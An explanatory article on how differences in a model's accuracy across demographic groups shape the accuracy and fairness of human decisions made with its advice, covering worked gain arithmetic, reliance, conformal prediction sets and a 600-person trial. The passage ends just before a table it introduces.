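# How differences in a model's accuracy between demographic groups lead to unequal decisions by the people it assists

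## From a model's accuracy to a person's decision

Machine-learning models often advise people instead of deciding for them, usually because law, professional accountability or caution requires a person to make the final decision. A dermatologist may examine a rash with a model's suggested diagnosis on the screen, and a judge may read a model's risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant. Many of these models are more accurate for some demographic groups than for others, and researchers have begun to measure how much that difference affects the decisions people make with a model's help.

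More accurate advice about one group may help people judge that group's cases better, widening a gap in the quality of their decisions that existed before they used the model. In experiments, the gap has sometimes widened, but it has also narrowed or hardly changed. Simple arithmetic explains how all three outcomes can happen.

### An everyday case and the terms it needs

A clinic receptionist, for example, might listen to voice messages and write down each caller's name, address and complaint. Software displays an automatic transcript beside the recording. For each word, the receptionist can copy the transcript or write what they heard.

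Speech recognition is more accurate for some groups of speakers than for others. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognition models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate model on these recordings had a word error rate (errors in the transcript as a share of the words spoken) of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. At these rates, a clinic receptionist using the model to transcribe calls would see about three times as many mistakes in the transcripts of Black callers as in those of white callers. The clinic's records may or may not end up with more mistakes about Black patients, because the receptionist also listens to the calls and could correct the transcripts.

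The transcription model in this story is a *decision aid*, a model whose output a person sees before making the final decision. Suppose receptionists using only the recordings get 95% of the details right for one group of callers and 90% for another. This 5-point difference is the *baseline gap*. With the transcript on the screen, they reach 98% and 91%. The *gain* for each group is the change in the receptionists' accuracy on that group's messages, here 3 points and 1 point, and the *gain gap* is the difference between the gains, 2 points. The difference in accuracy when receptionists use the aid, 7 points, is the *outcome gap*. *Reliance* is how often people adopt the model's output, whether it is right or wrong. The group on which the model is more accurate is the *easy group*, and the other is the *hard group*. These names describe the model and its data and imply nothing about the people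 in either group.

The receptionist's gain in accuracy matters to the callers, because a letter sent to the wrong address never reaches them.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) defines the gain as people's accuracy with the aid minus the accuracy of a control group without it, and uses this measure in a trial with 600 people. It calls the largest difference in gain between any two groups "disparate impact". In discrimination law, that phrase refers to a neutral-looking rule that falls more heavily on a protected group, so "gain gap" is the safer term. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same measure, because a tool can meet one statistical standard for every group and still help people much more with some groups' cases than with others'.

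### Why models are less accurate for some groups

The most familiar cause of an accuracy gap between two groups is scarce training data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the gap into three parts. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one particular sample, and it usually falls as the sample grows. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that remains when the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups well. Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the information it receives, so only new kinds of measurement would reduce it.

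Accents in English show how a shortage of data can persist. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared the word error rate for mainstream American or southern British English with the rate for the worst-served accent. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets. Some new systems did far worse on a minority accent than older ones had. Metzger and colleagues attribute this partly to what developers measure. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports took any account of accent. A company that never tests its system on an accent is unlikely to notice when an update makes the system worse at recognizing it.

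More data from a group does not always make a model more accurate on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text models repeatedly, varying one group's share of the final training data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when it trained on none of them as when it trained only on them, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. The researchers' explanation is that extra data matters more when a model's internal representations of the two groups differ more.

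Some groups' cases are also harder to judge from the information available. If most patients in one group are either clearly healthy or clearly ill, while many in another are borderline, even a perfect estimate of each patient's risk will produce more wrong diagnoses among the borderline patients. Retraining cannot remove this kind of gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) proves that even the best possible predictor for each group can perform unequally if the groups differ in how risk is distributed.

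The remaining cause is mislabelled training data, because a model learns from wrong labels as well as correct ones. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) took medical images, relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the altered data, and tested them against the correct labels. Where group membership could be detected from the images, as sex can be from chest X-rays, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group. Where it was hard to detect, they found no significant drop, because the model applied a single rule to everyone and had learned it mostly from correct labels. In practice, such errors can arise when software extracts diagnoses from radiology reports in several languages and makes more mistakes in one of them. If the test labels contain the same errors, the published accuracy figures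 will not reveal them.

### The arithmetic of a gain

When a question has two possible answers and a person forms a view before seeing the model's answer, the model can change the person's decision only if the two disagree. Switching to the model's answer then corrects an error if the model is right, and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one if the person is right.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, write this down as a formula for accuracy with an aid. An assisted person ends up right in three situations: both were right from the start; the person was right, the model was wrong and the person held firm; or the person was wrong, the model was right and the person switched. Adding up the three chances and subtracting the person's unaided accuracy leaves the gain:

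gain = P(person wrong, model right) × *r* − P(person right, model wrong) × *w*

Here *r* is how often the person switches towards right advice, and *w* is how often they switch towards wrong advice. The gain is the share of cases in which the aid corrects the person's error, minus the share in which it leads them to abandon a correct answer.

We can apply this to two hypothetical groups. Unaided people judge 70% of group A's cases correctly and 60% of group B's, a baseline gap of 10 points. The model is 90% accurate on group A and 65% on group B. We assume that the person's and the model's errors are independent, so the chance of any combination is the product of the separate chances. We also assume that people switch to right advice 50% of the time and to wrong advice 30% of the time.

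| Person alone | Model | Share of A's cases | Share of B's cases | Effect of the aid on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63% | 39% | None |
| Wrong | Right | 27% | 26% | A: +13.5 points; B: +13.0 points |
| Right | Wrong | 7% | 21% | A: −2.1 points; B: −6.3 points |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3% | 14% | None |

The model's assistance raises people's accuracy by 11.4 points for group A, to 81.4%, and by 6.7 points for group B, to 66.7%. This widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 14.7.

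The table also shows that nearly all of the gain gap comes from correct answers that people gave up because the model gave a different one, which happens three times as often in group B as in group A. The model corrects almost as many errors in group B as in group A, because although it is right less often about group B, people make more mistakes there for it to correct.

If the model were 90% accurate for both groups, people's accuracy on group B's cases would rise by 16.2 points to 76.2%, and the gap between the groups would shrink to 5.2 points. An equally accurate model narrows the baseline gap because people make more errors on group B, so there are more for the model to correct. The two groups' gains are equal when the model is about 77% accurate on group B. With these switching rates, a model could be about 12 points less accurate on group B than on group A and still narrow the gap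 slightly.

The formula rests on assumptions that real decisions will not always meet. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists all eight combinations of right and wrong for the person, the model and the final decision. The formula rules out two of them: the person and the model are both right but the final decision is wrong, or both are wrong but the final decision is right. These cases should be rare when there are only two possible answers, but they need not be when there are twenty possible diagnoses, because a doctor who sees a wrong suggestion that differs from their own wrong guess may think again and find the right one.

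The switching rates of 50% and 30% are illustrative too. Berger and colleagues estimated actual rates from ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People and models disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice about 20% of the time. Those rates give 77.8% for group A and 64.6% for group B in the example, a gap of 13.1 points. People's reluctance to switch reduces the effect of both right and wrong advice, but the gap still widens.

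### Four things that can differ between groups

The formula's four quantities may each differ between groups: the model's accuracy, people's unaided skill, the overlap between their errors and the model's, and people's reliance on the model.

Developers usually measure and publish the model's accuracy, but when that accuracy changes, the accuracy of the people it assists changes less. In the example, each extra point of model accuracy on group B adds only 0.38 points to the assisted person's accuracy, so raising the model's accuracy from 65% to 90% raises the person's by 9.5 points. A large gap in a model's accuracy between groups can therefore lead to a modest gap in the accuracy of people's decisions.

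When people are less skilled at judging a group's cases on their own, they have more errors for the model to correct and fewer correct answers to lose by following it. This is why group B gained more than group A once the model was equally accurate on both.

The overlap between the model's errors and the person's is harder to observe. If the model errs on exactly the cases the person gets wrong, it cannot correct any of the person's mistakes. In the example, with accuracy and switching rates held fixed, group B's gain could range from 2.5 points, if every model error fell on a case the person had also got wrong, to 9.5 points, if the two never erred on the same case. Group A's range is much narrower, from 10 to 12 points, because the model makes few errors for that group. Two groups with identical accuracy figures could therefore have different gains. For instance, a bad phone line might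 make the software and the receptionist get the same words wrong for one group of callers, while they get different words wrong for the other.

Overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's can also do harm, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). In its mathematical model, the person treats the AI's signal as if it were all new, so the shared evidence counts twice. With little overlap, the person always benefits from the AI. With a moderate amount, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no AI, and only a strong one makes up for the double counting. At that level of overlap, an AI of uneven quality could in principle help with one group's cases and hurt with another's.

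Then there is reliance, where a single number is not enough. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means telling the two kinds of advice apart and acting on the difference. People often manage this only weakly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to a set of 122 low-confidence questions. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong. (These figures count everyone who ended up with the model's answer, including people who would have chosen it anyway, so they are not switching rates. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance is invisible whenever the person's own judgment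 and the advice coincide.)

People's ability to tell good advice from bad can matter more than the model's accuracy. In the earlier example, the model is 65% accurate for group B. If people accepted wrong advice about group B 10% of the time instead of 30%, the gain would be 10.9 points, close to group A's 11.4. If they accepted it 60% of the time, the gain would be only 0.4 points.

These quantities also move together, so it is risky to change one in a formula and hold the rest fixed. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports an experiment in which 901 participants were more willing to take opposing advice from aids whose mistakes resembled human mistakes. High overlap may therefore come with high reliance. Aids with less human-like errors disagreed with people more often, and in an exploratory analysis they raised overall accuracy slightly more, though they fell further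 short of what they could have achieved. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a model far more accurate than its users can weaken their habit of correcting it, which they call the dominance trap. The calculation in which group B's model improved to 90% assumed, perhaps wrongly, that people would still reject 70% of its wrong advice.

### When a gain gap widens the outcome gap

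The outcome gap equals the baseline gap plus the gain gap, provided all three are subtracted in the same order. In the main example, subtracting group B from group A gives 10 + 4.7 = 14.7. With the equally accurate model, it gives 10 − 4.8 = 5.2. The two gain gaps are almost the same size, but only the first widens the outcome gap. The gap grows when the larger gain goes to the group whose cases people already judged better, and it shrinks or changes direction when the larger gain goes to the other group.

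Rearranging the same numbers can reverse which group receives more accurate decisions. Suppose people working alone judge 60% of group A's cases correctly and 70% of group B's, and the model is 90% accurate on A and 65% on B, as before. With the model's help, accuracy rises by 16.2 points for group A and only 2.4 for group B. Group B starts 10 points ahead and ends 3.8 points behind, at 72.4% against 76.2%. The 13.8-point difference in gains is the largest in any of these calculations, but it leaves the two groups closer together than they were.

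A researcher who reports only the size of the gain gap therefore leaves out which group was ahead at the start, and readers need this to tell whether the groups end up further apart. Cresswell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use measures that take the largest difference in gain regardless of who was ahead. These measures suit their question, which is whether an aid benefits all groups alike.

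### Percentage points and odds ratios

Studies report gains in accuracy either in percentage points, which are the difference between two accuracy rates, or as an *odds ratio*. Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 75 to 25, or 3. The odds ratio is the odds with the aid divided by the odds without it. A value of 1 means that the aid made no difference, and a value below 1 means that it reduced accuracy.

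Regression methods for right-or-wrong answers typically give results as odds ratios. Cresswell and colleagues chose such a method because each participant answered many questions, and treating those answers as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. To compare groups, they divide one group's odds ratio by another's and report the largest such ratio, *maxROR*. In the main example, the odds ratio is 1.88 for group A and 1.34 for group B, which gives a maxROR of 1.40. Group A gained more in this example whether the gain is measured in points or odds ratios.

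Near 0% or 100% they can disagree. Here are two further groups:

| | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain in points | Odds without | Odds with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 95% | 98% | 3 | 19 | 49 | 2.58 |
| Group D | 60% | 70% | 10 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 1.56 |

Group C rose from 95% to 98% and group D from 60% to 70%, so group D gained over three times as many percentage points. Group C had the larger odds ratio, because its rise removed three of every five remaining errors, while group D's removed one in four. Whether the outcome gap narrowed also depends on the measure. It fell from 35 to 28 points, but the ratio between the two groups' odds rose from about 13 to 21. A rise from 2% to 5% has the same odds ratio as the rise from 95% to 98%.

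Percentage points and odds ratios are both valid measures. Percentage points show how many more people out of a hundred get a correct decision, which is usually what a hospital or a court wants to know. Odds ratios are useful for comparing effects across tasks with very different baseline accuracy. But a claim that an aid "helped one group more" is incomplete without the underlying percentages, at least when one group's accuracy is close to its minimum or maximum.

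Similarly, a speech recognition model can have low error rates but a large relative gap between groups. Ginjala and colleagues found that the model with the lowest error rate for Black speakers, 8.5%, had an error rate three times as high for them as for white speakers. That relative gap was wider than in much less accurate models. An older model's error rate for its worst-served ethnic group was only 1.58 times the rate for its best-served group, but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%. The older model's gap was about 15 percentage points, compared with less than 6 for the newer one. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's error rate along with the relative gap.

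### Accuracy and other outcomes

Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment, and the people being judged may care more about which decision they get than about how often decisions are right. Suppose a judge with a decision aid must detain or release the defendants in two groups of 100. In each group, 50 would commit a new offence if released, and the judge gets 80 cases right. In the first group, all 20 mistakes are detentions of people who would not have offended, so the judge detains 70. In the second, all 20 are releases of people who go on to offend, so the judge detains 30. The detention rates differ by 40 percentage points even though the outcome gap in accuracy is zero.

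For this reason, many studies look at particular kinds of error. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, gave participants eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people who belonged to a stated profession. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the share of qualified candidates who were picked. Because participants had to pick four people, each wrong pick also excluded a qualified candidate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a related standard called equality of opportunity. In lending, it would mean that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. They show that recommendations that meet this standard can lead to decisions that do not if the decision-maker follows them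 more often for some groups than for others, which is called selective compliance.

Measuring only the accuracy of people's decisions can hide an AI's effect on them, because their errors can shift between groups while their overall accuracy stays the same. In the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants were right about 60% of the time when working alone, 59% with an AI's advice, and 60% when the advice came with an explanation of its fairness. These differences were far from significant. However, the gap between men and women in how often participants wrongly granted parole did differ significantly between conditions, while the corresponding gap by race did not.

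## How prediction sets are built, and what changes when each group has its own threshold

A decision aid can give a short list of possible answers instead of a single one. For example, a model that suggests diagnoses can show a dermatologist "eczema or psoriasis" and leave the choice to them. This list is a *prediction set*. Its *set size* is the number of answers in it, and a set with one answer is a *singleton*. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

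The simplest lists have a fixed length, such as the model's three most likely answers. They look the same whether the model is nearly certain or close to guessing, and developers cannot choose the coverage in advance. With *conformal prediction*, developers choose a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method makes the list longer when the model is less certain. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared the two kinds of list on photographs of common objects taken from awkward angles. Lists of three contained the right label 95.0% of the time. Conformal sets contained it 94.1% of the time, with an average of 1.68 labels.

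Developers can change the lists without retraining the model. Their choice of method therefore affects how short and specific the lists are for each group's cases, even if the model's accuracy on each group stays the same.

### The standard procedure

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual steps:

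1. Train a classifier, a model that gives each possible label a probability. For one patient's rash, it might give eczema 65%, psoriasis 22% and three other conditions the remaining 13%.
2. Choose a score for how badly a label fits a case. The simplest is one minus the label's probability, so eczema scores 0.35 and psoriasis 0.78.
3. Collect calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. For each one, record the score of the right label. A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability.
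4. Sort these scores and choose a threshold. For 90% coverage with *n* cases, it is the score in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 500 cases, that is the 451st score.
5. For each new case, score every possible label and show the ones at or below the threshold.

On average, the sets for new cases will then contain the right label at least 90% of the time. The proof depends only on how the scores rank, so the model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. The right label for a new patient also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the patient comes from the same population as the 500 calibration cases, that score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions when ranked with theirs. The chance that it falls at or below the 451st calibration score is therefore 451 in 501, or just over 90%.

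The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Technically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new case in among the others would make no statistical difference. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. If developers calibrate it on equal numbers of infants and adults, but 95% of the patients it is used on are adults, the guarantee no longer holds. Developers can correct for this by giving the adult calibration cases more weight, if they know how the mix of patients has changed.

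### What the guarantee leaves out

A set can meet its coverage target and still be useless. If the scores were random numbers, the method would reach 90% coverage by listing about nine of every ten possible diagnoses. Better scores produce smaller sets at the same coverage.

The guarantee is also an average over everyone. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, overall coverage is still 90%. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual without further assumptions about the data, so researchers usually aim for coverage within groups they define in advance.

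Real models can come close to this imaginary case. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied models that tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training photographs nearly always showed waterbirds over water, so the models tended to misclassify waterbirds on land. One model's prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration cases, too few to affect the threshold much. The failure was milder on a second task, judging hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where ordinary models' sets contained the right label for 80% to 82% of the worst-served group.

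### One threshold, or one for each group

The usual method, *pooled calibration*, sets one threshold using the calibration scores from all groups combined. Researchers often call this marginal calibration. *Group calibration*, also known as Mondrian or conditional calibration, sets a separate threshold for each group using only that group's scores.

Suppose a developer has nine calibration cases from an easy group and nine from a hard group, and wants 80% coverage. These are the scores of the right labels:

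| Group | Scores, from best fit to worst |
|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Hard | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

Pooled calibration uses all 18 scores, and 0.8 × 19 is 15.2, which rounds up to 16, so the threshold is the 16th-lowest score, 0.80. Group calibration uses each group's 9 scores separately, and 0.8 × 10 is 8, so each group's threshold is its 8th-lowest score, which is 0.40 for the easy group and 0.90 for the hard group. A label's score is one minus its probability, so a label is included in the prediction set only if its probability is at least one minus the threshold.

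| Calibration | Group | Threshold | Minimum probability | Calibration cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Easy | 0.80 | 20% | 9 of 9 |
| Pooled | Hard | 0.80 | 20% | 7 of 9 |
| Group | Easy | 0.40 | 60% | 8 of 9 |
| Group | Hard | 0.90 | 10% | 8 of 9 |

The pooled threshold is too generous for the easy group and too strict for the hard one. Separate thresholds even out the coverage, but they do so by removing labels from the easy group's lists and adding labels to the hard group's. Here is what happens to two new patients:

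| Diagnosis | Easy-group patient | Hard-group patient |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 65% | 40% |
| Psoriasis | 22% | 27% |
| Ringworm | 7% | 16% |
| Rosacea | 4% | 12% |
| Scabies | 2% | 5% |
| **Pooled set** | Eczema, psoriasis | Eczema, psoriasis |
| **Group set** | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm, rosacea |

Under pooled calibration, each patient's doctor sees two diagnoses. Under group calibration, one doctor sees one diagnosis and the other sees four, although the model's probabilities have not changed. Two diagnoses cannot both have a probability of at least 60%, so the easy group's lists never contain more than one, and they are empty if no diagnosis reaches 60%. Some versions of the method avoid empty lists by always including the most likely diagnosis.

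Larger datasets show the same trade-off. In the photographs of people from Cresswell and colleagues' 600-participant trial, coverage differed by 11.4 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered age groups under pooled calibration, and average set size differed by 0.75 labels. Group calibration cut the coverage difference to 2.6 points but raised the size difference to 3.16 labels. The size difference between women and men also grew, from 0.03 to 0.43 labels for written biographies and from 0.07 to 0.71 for voice recordings.

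Octadion and colleagues found that separate thresholds widened the differences in set size in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. For one model, separate thresholds raised coverage of waterbirds on land from 51% to 85%, and the group's average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. There were only two possible labels, so more than a quarter of the group's sets must have listed both, which gives the reader no information about which is correct.

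Their experiments also show why equal coverage is weak evidence of an equally good model. They trained models in several ways, some designed to improve accuracy on the worst-served group. The choice of training method changed that group's coverage by up to 36 percentage points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. A developer can therefore bring a poor model close to equal coverage by making the lists longer for the group it serves badly.

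### Smaller samples, less certain thresholds

Splitting the calibration cases by group leaves fewer cases for setting each threshold. In the example, each group's threshold covers 8 of the 9 cases the developer used to set it, or 89%. According to the formula in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the expected coverage for new cases is the threshold's position divided by one more than the number of cases. Here that is 8 / (9 + 1), or 80%, which is exactly the target.

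This is an average over all the samples of nine the developer might have drawn, and any one sample can give lower coverage. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that coverage from small samples is often well below the stated level. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation, which implies that about one in five samples of nine would produce a threshold with true coverage below 70%. They suggest using around 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

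Minority groups are the least likely to have that many calibration cases. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the calibration data included 2,144 photographs of people who looked middle-aged but only 299 of people who looked over 65. By the same formula, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.6 percentage points for the middle-aged group and 1.7 for the older group.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the choice between pooled and group calibration as a trade-off between two errors. Group calibration removes the error from pooling groups with different scores but increases the error from small samples. Neither method protects a group whose new patients differ from its calibration cases, as can happen when a model is used at another hospital.

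### Fixing the average size instead

The trial also used *average-k* sets, for which developers choose the average number of labels per set instead of the coverage. Suppose there are 100 calibration photographs and 20 possible occupations. The model produces 2,000 probabilities, one for each occupation in each photograph. For an average of 2.5 labels per photograph, the developer keeps the 250 highest probabilities and uses the lowest of these as the cutoff for new photographs, without needing to know the correct occupations.

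Average-k sets lack the conformal guarantee. For a fair comparison, Cresswell and colleagues adjusted *k* until the sets reached about 90% coverage on a separate batch of cases with known answers. The method fixes the average set size only across everyone, so one group can still receive larger sets than another. In the photographs, the largest difference between age groups was 1.10 labels in average set size and 5.8 percentage points in coverage.

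If the score were simply one minus a label's probability, average-k and pooled calibration would produce nearly identical sets at the same coverage, because both would apply one minimum probability to every label. The sets differed in the trial because the researchers used more elaborate scores for the two conformal methods. For photographs and voices, a label's score depended on the total probability of the labels ranked above it and included a penalty for labels far down the ranking. For biographies, the score depended mainly on the label's rank and the probability of the top label.

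### The case for equal coverage

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020) proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness in *With Malice Towards None*. In one of their examples, a college admissions office uses software to predict students' grades after two years. When the prediction is a number, the prediction set is a range, and the length of the range replaces set size. They argue that if the office expects the range to contain the true grade 90% of the time, that should hold for every protected group. Otherwise the office would be relying on a 90% figure that is wrong for some students.

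Part of the appeal of equal coverage is that it does not dictate the decision. Romano and colleagues wanted to separate the statistical question of what the data show from the policy question of how to act on it. Many other fairness standards require equal error rates or equal rates of favourable predictions. Some of these conflict with one another, and critics had argued that enforcing them can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Equal coverage requires only that the uncertainty be reported equally reliably for each group. It also works with any model, and all groups can share one model trained on everyone's data.

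Their worked example uses a US survey of 15,656 people to predict how much medical care each person used, including doctor and hospital visits. The target was 90% coverage for both white and non-white people. The adaptive method in the table estimates a low and a high value for each person before calibration, so its ranges are wider for people whose use of care is harder to predict.

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Range length, non-white | Range length, white |
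|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Simple, group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Adaptive, pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Adaptive, group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

The lengths are on a logarithmic scale, so a length of 2.91 means the top of the range is roughly 18 times the bottom. Separate thresholds reduced this ratio to about 15 for non-white people and raised it to about 23 for white people, who were the hard group here.

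The adaptive method came close to equal coverage with a single threshold, and group thresholds then made little difference. Its ranges were still much longer for white people. Unequal lengths can therefore come from how a method measures uncertainty as well as from a decision to equalize coverage. However, adaptive scores do not always equalize coverage. The bird model also used an adaptive score, and it covered only 51% of its worst-served group.

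Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection that longer ranges for one group are unfair. They replied that a long range exposes a weakness that people can try to fix, for example by collecting more data from that group or measuring something more informative. Genetic tools for predicting disease are less accurate for many people because developers built them mostly on European samples, and Romano and colleagues would rather make this visible than hide it. Sometimes more data will not help, because the outcome varies more in one group. Making the ranges equally long would then require making predictions for the other group artificially vague, and they thought data analysts should not make that choice alone.

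Romano and colleagues treated equal coverage as a requirement and equal length as a desirable property to pursue only after weighing the drawbacks. Researchers set similar priorities in statistical testing, where they first limit the rate of false alarms and then look for the most sensitive test within that limit. The first version of *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) had suggested that ranges with both equal coverage and equal length might be a "landmark" of fair treatment. The 2020 version dropped that sentence and cautioned against assuming that a fair method must produce ranges of equal length.

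Group calibration requires data on each person's group, which Romano and colleagues acknowledged the law sometimes forbids decision-makers to use. Octadion and colleagues tried predicting the group from the image instead. In 30 of 34 comparisons using one type of score, coverage of the worst-served group was within 2 percentage points of its coverage with true groups. But this means guessing a sensitive fact about someone who has not disclosed it, and Octadion and colleagues advise against using such guesses in decisions about individuals.

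Many researchers adopted equal coverage as the test of whether prediction sets are fair. Equal coverage is a standard for how developers construct the sets, and Liu and colleagues, who favour equal set size, distinguish it from fairness in the decisions people make using them. A list of four diagnoses can be as reliable as a list of one, but the doctor still has to choose among the four. Cresswell and colleagues ran their trial to find out how well people make such choices.

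## Photographs, biographies and voices: a trial with 600 people

If people choose better from short lists of suggestions, group calibration could help them more with some groups' cases than with others'. Cresswell and colleagues tested this in a trial with 600 people, after a team with some of the same members had noticed in an earlier trial that the help was uneven.

### The trial that raised the question

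In 2024, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether prediction sets improve people's decisions. They recruited 450 people online and gave each person one of three tasks. Some named everyday objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second. Others chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, and the rest classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as an athlete or a company. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets.

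On every task, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three, even though the lists contained the right answer slightly more often (94.4% versus 91.8%).

The benefit varied with the kind of object in the photograph. People working alone were fairly consistent across the 20 kinds, while the model was good at some and poor at others. People who saw the model's suggestions tended to do worse than people working alone on objects it was poor at, such as bandages, batteries and blankets, and tended to do better on objects where it outperformed people, such as candles and sandals. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so they reported it without significance tests. It concerned kinds of object rather than groups of people, but they warned that a model's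 bias against a group of people could carry over to its users' decisions in the same way.

Two follow-up experiments with 150 more people suggested why. In one, the researchers replaced the photograph model, which was 83.3% accurate, with one that was 61.1% accurate. Conformal sets from the stronger model helped people much more, and far more of those sets contained a single label. Using a model on a group for which it is less accurate is similar to using the weaker model.

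In the other follow-up, they kept the Reddit model and the target coverage but tuned the method less carefully, so the average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. For sets of any given size, people did about equally well in both versions. The difference was that the version with larger sets produced fewer singletons, on which people did best. This was the trial's most direct test of set size, but it was weak because the 2.2-point fall is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8 points and could easily be chance.

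### How the fairness trial worked

For the second trial, published in 2025, Cresswell and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They predicted that prediction sets can help people more with some groups' cases than with others', and that this gap would be larger under group calibration than under pooled calibration. If short sets are more useful, most of the help should go to the group for which the model already works well, because group calibration shortens that group's sets. They called this a Matthew effect, in which "the rich get richer". In the opposite case, a Robin Hood effect, the hard group would get more of the help.

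The trial again used three tasks: judging occupations from photographs, judging occupations from written biographies, and judging emotions from recorded voices. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw average-k sets, 50 saw pooled sets and 50 saw group-calibrated sets. Each participant took part in only one of these 12 combinations. Within a task, all the sets came from the same model and were designed for 90% coverage.

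Participants read the instructions, saw one labelled example of each possible answer, and practised on 20 cases. They then each judged 50 test cases, giving 30,000 test responses. The screen showed every possible answer. Participants with an aid also saw the model's shorter list and its expected coverage, and could choose an answer outside that list. There was no time limit, and participants received a fixed payment plus a penny for each correct answer.

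After every response, even during the test, the screen showed the correct answer. Cresswell and colleagues included this feedback because it improves the quality of the data and lets people keep refining their strategy. It also let participants quickly notice how often the lists failed, which few professionals can do. A recruiter or a doctor may wait months to learn whether a suggestion was right, if they ever do. The participants were members of the public who spoke fluent English, and more than half were under 30.

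Each participant judged one of ten fixed batches of 50 cases, so people with and without an aid saw the same material. No condition could look better just because its cases were easier. But each task used at most 500 different cases, no matter how many people took part.

The researchers estimated an odds ratio for each group and each kind of prediction set. Their regression adjusted for the difficulty of each case, which they measured by the size of its pooled prediction set.

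### Photographs of people at work

The photographs came from FACET, a dataset for studying bias in computer vision. Participants saw a picture of one person for one second, then chose the person's occupation or activity from 20 options, such as guitarist, farmer, motorcyclist and tennis player. Objects in the picture, such as a guitar or a racket, could reveal the answer. Annotators had already grouped the people by how old they looked, as under 25, 25 to 65, over 65, or unknown.

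The model was CLIP, a general-purpose system that matches images to text. It had no extra training for this task and got 70.0% of the photographs right. Its accuracy was 22.2 percentage points higher for the youngest group than for the oldest.

The table gives the odds ratios for each age group. An asterisk marks those that differ from 1 (no effect) at the 5% significance level.

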